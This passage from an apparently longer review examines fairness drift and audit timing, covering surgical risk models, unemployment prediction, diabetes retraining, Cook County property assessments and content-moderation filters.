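The comparison covers only selection rates. For the funding classifier retrained monthly, the gap in false-negative rates averaged 7.6 points, but Almuzaini and colleagues don't report the largest monthly gap.

In a study of intensive-care records, averaging over several years hid a spike in the gap between white and Black patients. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) mainly examines whether privacy protection harms medical models. Using 21,877 hospital stays, the researchers trained models to predict, among other things, when a patient would need a drug that raises blood pressure. They measured the gap in AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the models without privacy protection, the gap averaged 0.7 points or less over the years,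 but the yearly figures show a spike in 2007. With eleven yearly figures, a gap of 10 points in a single year would move the average by only 0.9 points.

An audit of the average would have passed these models, though no hospital used them. The spike may not have been real drift. The paper charts it without stating its size, and the data contain only about 2,000 stays a year, few of them by Black patients. The spike appeared at every level of privacy protection, but this is weak evidence of drift because all the models were tested on the same patients. The best-known disruption in these records, a software change between 2008 and 2009, came after the spike.

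### Ten years of surgery at US veterans' hospitals

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of 1,739,666 operations on about a million patients at hospitals of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Their models predicted whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them on every quarter from January 2014 to September 2023. The models imitate a risk calculator that US surgeons have used for more than a decade, but doctors never used these versions, so the predictions did not affect anyone's treatment.

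Overall accuracy fell for all three outcomes, but the gaps between groups changed in different ways. The table shows the main trends with and without model updates. Calibration here means how closely predicted risks match observed rates.

| Groups and measure | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White patients, accuracy for pneumonia | Gap widened | Gap still widened |
| Black and White patients, accuracy for readmission | Gap stable | Gap stable |
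| Women and men, accuracy for readmission | Gap widened | Gap stayed near its starting size |
| Women and men, accuracy for death | Gap widened | Gap widened less |
| Women and men, accuracy for pneumonia | Gap widened | Gap widened about as much |
| Women and men, calibration for pneumonia | Gap narrowed | Gap stable, but larger in later years than without updates |

The readmission model's performance declined while the gap between Black and White patients stayed the same, making it a real example of drift that affects two groups about equally. The pneumonia model became less accurate for both races, but more so for Black patients. A monitor of overall performance would have detected this decline but not that it was unequal, so the study is only a partial example of an average hiding one group's problem.

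Davis and colleagues don't report a gap for the ten years combined, so we don't know whether a pooled audit would have passed the pneumonia model. Pooling could well have made the gap look smaller. In the 2013 test data, the model was 1.3 points more accurate for Black patients. Its accuracy for them then fell faster, so the gap presumably closed and then reopened in the opposite direction. If so, the early quarters would partly cancel the later ones in a pooled figure.

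The accuracy gap also says little about missed cases of pneumonia. If p is the share of patients with the outcome,

accuracy = p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × (1 − false-positive rate).

About 2.3% of patients developed pneumonia, so a 10-point rise in the false-negative rate would lower accuracy by only 0.23 points, while the same rise in the false-positive rate would lower it by nearly 10. The widening gap in accuracy therefore came almost entirely from false positives, with the model increasingly marking Black patients as high-risk when they did not develop pneumonia.

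In the 2013 test data, the pneumonia model was 9 points more accurate for women than for men, yet its false-negative rate was 17.9 points higher for women. The readmission model's false-negative rate was 13.8 points higher for women. Even without any drift, both models would have failed a pre-launch audit that allowed a gap of up to 10 points in false-negative rates. Because women had these complications less often than men, a single risk threshold can mark fewer women as high-risk, which produces fewer false positives among them but more false negatives. Davis and colleagues warn that a shared threshold makes some gaps unavoidable when outcome rates differ between groups.

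The starting gap in false-negative rates for pneumonia between Black and White patients was −3.4 points, with a 95% interval from about −11 to +5. The model would pass a simple comparison with a 5-point tolerance, but the interval is too wide to certify that the gap is within that tolerance.

Even this study has few cases with which to measure false negatives each quarter. Black patients had about 7,300 operations a quarter, of which roughly 170 led to pneumonia if their rate matched the average. Women had about 3,700 operations and fewer than 90 cases of pneumonia. The 95% margin of error for a quarterly gap between Black and White patients would be about 1 percentage point for accuracy but 7 points for false-negative rates. Between women and men, it would be at least 11 points for false-negative rates. This may be why the clearest trends are in accuracy and false-positive rates.

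Davis and colleagues tested for straight-line trends, a method that is good at detecting a gap that grows slowly over ten years but could easily miss one that opened and closed again, for example during the disruption of 2020. They ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, though they used a 1% significance level instead of the usual 5% to limit false positives. They describe the study as exploratory.

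### What updating does to a gap

The updates in the table came from a maintenance program that treated all patients as one population. It used a one-sided version of ADWIN to detect growing errors in calibration. After an alarm, it could adjust the predicted risks to fit recent patients or leave the model unchanged. Over the ten years, it recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

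Men make up 91% of the patients, so the updates mostly correct errors that affect men. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men but not for women, which made the two groups more equal. The updates improved calibration more for men than for women, so the gap in later years was larger than it would have been without them. An auditor who looked only at this gap would have preferred the model without updates, even though updating helped both groups.

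Updates can also improve one measure of performance while worsening another. They restored the readmission model's accuracy and calibration to their starting levels or better. But the original model had been finding a growing share of the patients who were readmitted, and the updates reduced that share to below its starting level. A hospital that wanted to avoid missed cases might reasonably have rejected the updates.

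In their discussion, Davis and colleagues write that updating the pneumonia model eased some of the widening gap in its accuracy between women and men. But in their results section they report no effect, with p-values of 0.73 to 0.75. The detailed result seems more reliable.

Training a new model every year doesn't prevent fairness drift either. Schenk and Kern (2024), in *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, used German labour-market records from 2010 to 2016 to predict who would stay unemployed for more than a year. For each year, they trained a model with the same settings and tested it on the following year's cases. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates, hardly changed, but the gap in false-negative rates between non-German and German job seekers grew considerably. The gap between the shares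 of each group that the models marked as likely to stay unemployed also grew considerably, and came to exceed the real gap in long-term unemployment.

This is a clearer case of concealment than the surgical study, because an employment office that monitored only overall performance would have had no reason to investigate. However, the models were not in use. Schenk and Kern also chart the gaps without giving a pooled figure. Pooling a gap that grows every year would understate its latest size, but their text doesn't show whether the pooled gap would have met a particular tolerance. The data also cover at most six pairs of years, too few to distinguish a lasting trend from a temporary one.

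The choice of training data may matter more than how often a model is updated. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) simulated repeated retraining on four public datasets about young people with type 1 diabetes. The models predicted which weeks would have several episodes of very high blood sugar. The data cover 496 participants and about 11,300 weeks, split into six batches in date order. The study compared models trained on all past data, on the latest batch, or on a random sample of past data about the size of one batch. It also included a model that was never updated.

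Training on the latest batch alone consistently widened the gaps in true-positive and selection rates between groups. Both other forms of retraining gave smaller and steadier gaps. The random sample of past data was no larger than a typical batch, so a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation. It included people from every earlier batch, whereas each recent batch came from only about 17 to 30 participants. A window short enough to measure a gap well may therefore be too short for retraining the model.

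The Bilionis study tests retraining methods, not models in hospitals. Its gaps are also noisy because each batch has so few participants, and several weeks of data from the same child are not independent cases. Ceross and Zhu showed with simulated audits that the effect of an update is hard to measure even with larger samples. The Bilionis result is a good reason to compare groups before and after an update, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other models.

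### House values that stayed fixed while prices moved

Cook County's property assessments come from a system that determines real tax bills. They are valuations instead of classifications, so they have no false negatives or false positives. Liu measures unfairness by comparing each home's assessed value with its sale price:

log(assessed value ÷ sale price) = constant + slope × log(sale price).

A negative slope means the county assesses cheaper homes at a higher share of their price. With a slope of −0.46, a home that sells for half as much as another has an assessment ratio about 38% higher. Its owner's effective tax rate is higher by the same percentage if both homes have the same tax rate and exemptions.

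The county revalues a third of its territory each year, so each home keeps its assessed value for three years. In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 before the next revaluation. The extra tax rate on the cheaper home in the example fell from 38% to 30%, though no assessed value had changed. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of the area's neighbourhoods but rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth.

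This drift made the system fairer. Suppose the county values a cheap home at 100% of its price and an expensive one at 80%. If the cheap home's price rises by 20% and the expensive home's price stays the same, the county's valuation of the cheap home falls to 83% of its price, close to the expensive home's 80%. In an area where assessments had been fair, the same price movement would have made owners of expensive homes pay too much.

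A pooled audit of the southern suburbs would have shown that cheaper homes were over-assessed, and so would an audit of any single year between 2017 and 2020. But the pooled audit would have overstated how much over-assessment remained by 2020.

The drift also affects how well a new algorithm appears to work. The county introduced a machine-learning system in Chicago in 2021, the northern suburbs in 2022 and the southern suburbs in 2023. In Chicago, the slope had been about −0.43 and rose by an average of 0.216 over the next two years, which removed about half of the over-assessment of cheaper homes. In Liu's example, the tax bill on a $200,000 home would fall by about $660 a year relative to that on a home worth about $543,000. In the southern suburbs, the same system changed the slope by only −0.01, with a standard error of 0.03. Faster price growth in cheap neighbourhoods and an earlier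 revaluation had already removed some of the unfairness there.

Price growth stalled in 2023 in the neighbourhoods where it had been fastest, so the system's new values there were too high. In Chicago, prices in such neighbourhoods kept rising, and the same system's values became too low. An auditor who examined only one launch could therefore credit or blame the algorithm for changes in error caused by the housing market.

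The Chicago result is fairly strong but rests on only three areas with different launch dates. Under Liu's preferred test, its p-value is 0.03 when the analysis includes price and race, and 0.08 when it includes price alone. Liu also says that why accuracy did not improve in the southern suburbs is less certain than the price movements themselves.

### Timing audits by the market

Because of this drift, Liu argues for timing audits by changes in the market instead of by the calendar or changes in the software. If cheap and expensive homes rise in price at different rates while their assessed values stay fixed, fairness must have changed. An auditor can predict the direction of the change from sale prices before measuring it.

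The argument is strongest against rules that require a new assessment only after somebody substantially modifies the system, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act. Such a rule would not have triggered a new audit when the southern suburbs changed between 2017 and 2020. The argument is weaker against annual audits, because the slope moved by only 0.08 in about three years, or less than 0.03 a year on average. An annual audit that used only recent sales would have tracked that change fairly well. Timing audits by the market would offer a larger advantage if prices changed suddenly just after an audit.

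The surgical data allow a rough test of the same idea for classifiers. The nearest equivalent to house prices is each group's outcome rate, which a hospital can track without a model. Readmission rates were higher for Black than for White patients, particularly between 2016 and 2020, so a hospital that used this difference to trigger audits would have audited the readmission model. Yet the racial gaps in that model's performance stayed stable. Overall pneumonia rates were much steadier, but the racial gap in the pneumonia model's accuracy widened. A hospital that relied on outcome rates to decide which model to audit could therefore have chosen the wrong one.

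House prices work better than hospital outcome rates because they are part of the fairness measure. When a price rises and the assessed value doesn't, the ratio of assessed value to price falls. A hospital's outcome rates have no such fixed relation to a classifier's errors. But price movements don't show whether a new valuation is right. Liu found the 2023 errors by comparing the new values with later sales. It would therefore be safer to bring an audit forward when prices move than to postpone one because they haven't.

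### Moderation filters

Baumeister and colleagues followed Google Play's moderation system, which was also in real use, through December 2025. Its share of automated decisions stayed high for Italian and English content but often dipped for German on weekdays. Suppose the German share is 78% on weekdays and 99% at weekends, the English share is always 95%, and every day has the same number of decisions. The gap, English minus German, would be 17 points on weekdays, −4 at weekends and 11 over the month. An audit with a tolerance of 15 points would pass the month but fail every weekday. A seven-day window would also hide the pattern, because each window would contain one full weekly cycle.

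Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some languages may have too few fluent human moderators. The German pattern would fit a team that works Monday to Friday, though the records don't confirm this. Who was worse off depends on whether people or software made more mistakes. Records of moderation decisions omit content that nobody acted on, so an auditor can't calculate how much harmful content the system missed in each language.

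Sampling noise would be a minor problem on the largest platforms. Instagram alone submits about 5.5 million records a day to the same European database, so an outsider could measure gaps in automation over very short windows without the company's help. To measure gaps in error rates, the outsider would also need a sample of content reliably labelled with the correct decision.

A filter can also change without its users noticing. When researchers resubmitted an old set of prompts to Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic a text is, the scores had changed. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and about 200 moved the other way. A survey, *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), cites work showing that such shifts can change the ranking of language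 models evaluated with the service. An old audit of such a filter may therefore not describe the current version.

These changes are in overall scores, so they don't show whether scores for texts about some groups moved more than others. Other researchers have found errors that differ by group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which examines commercial moderation services, cites evidence that Perspective API removes too much content about LGBTQIA+ communities. But no published study appears to have tracked error rates by group over time in a moderation filter built on a language model. The monthly toxicity figures from Almuzaini and colleagues come close, but their classifier used an older, much simpler representation of words, and the monthly results they describe are mainly selection rates rather than error rates.

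In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) monitor a more modern filter built on a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Their program compares new comments with a reference batch and updates the filter if any of several measures changes too much. On later comments from the public Civil Comments dataset, an update raised the share of toxic comments that the filter caught from 84.5% to 87.8%. On a second dataset, of hate speech, the share rose from 71.1% to 85.2%.

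Two of the program's measures resemble group error rates but track something else. One is how many comments attack people for their identity, which can rise while the filter's error rates for every group stay the same. The other is the share of all comments that are both toxic and missed. If a filter's false-negative rate stays at 20%, meaning it misses 20% of toxic comments, this share still doubles from 1% to 2% when toxic comments rise from 5% to 10% of the total. Neither measure would show that the filter had begun to miss more attacks on one religion and fewer on another. Civil Comments includes comment dates and labels for the identities mentioned, so researchers could already calculate monthly false-negative rates for groups with enough toxic comments.
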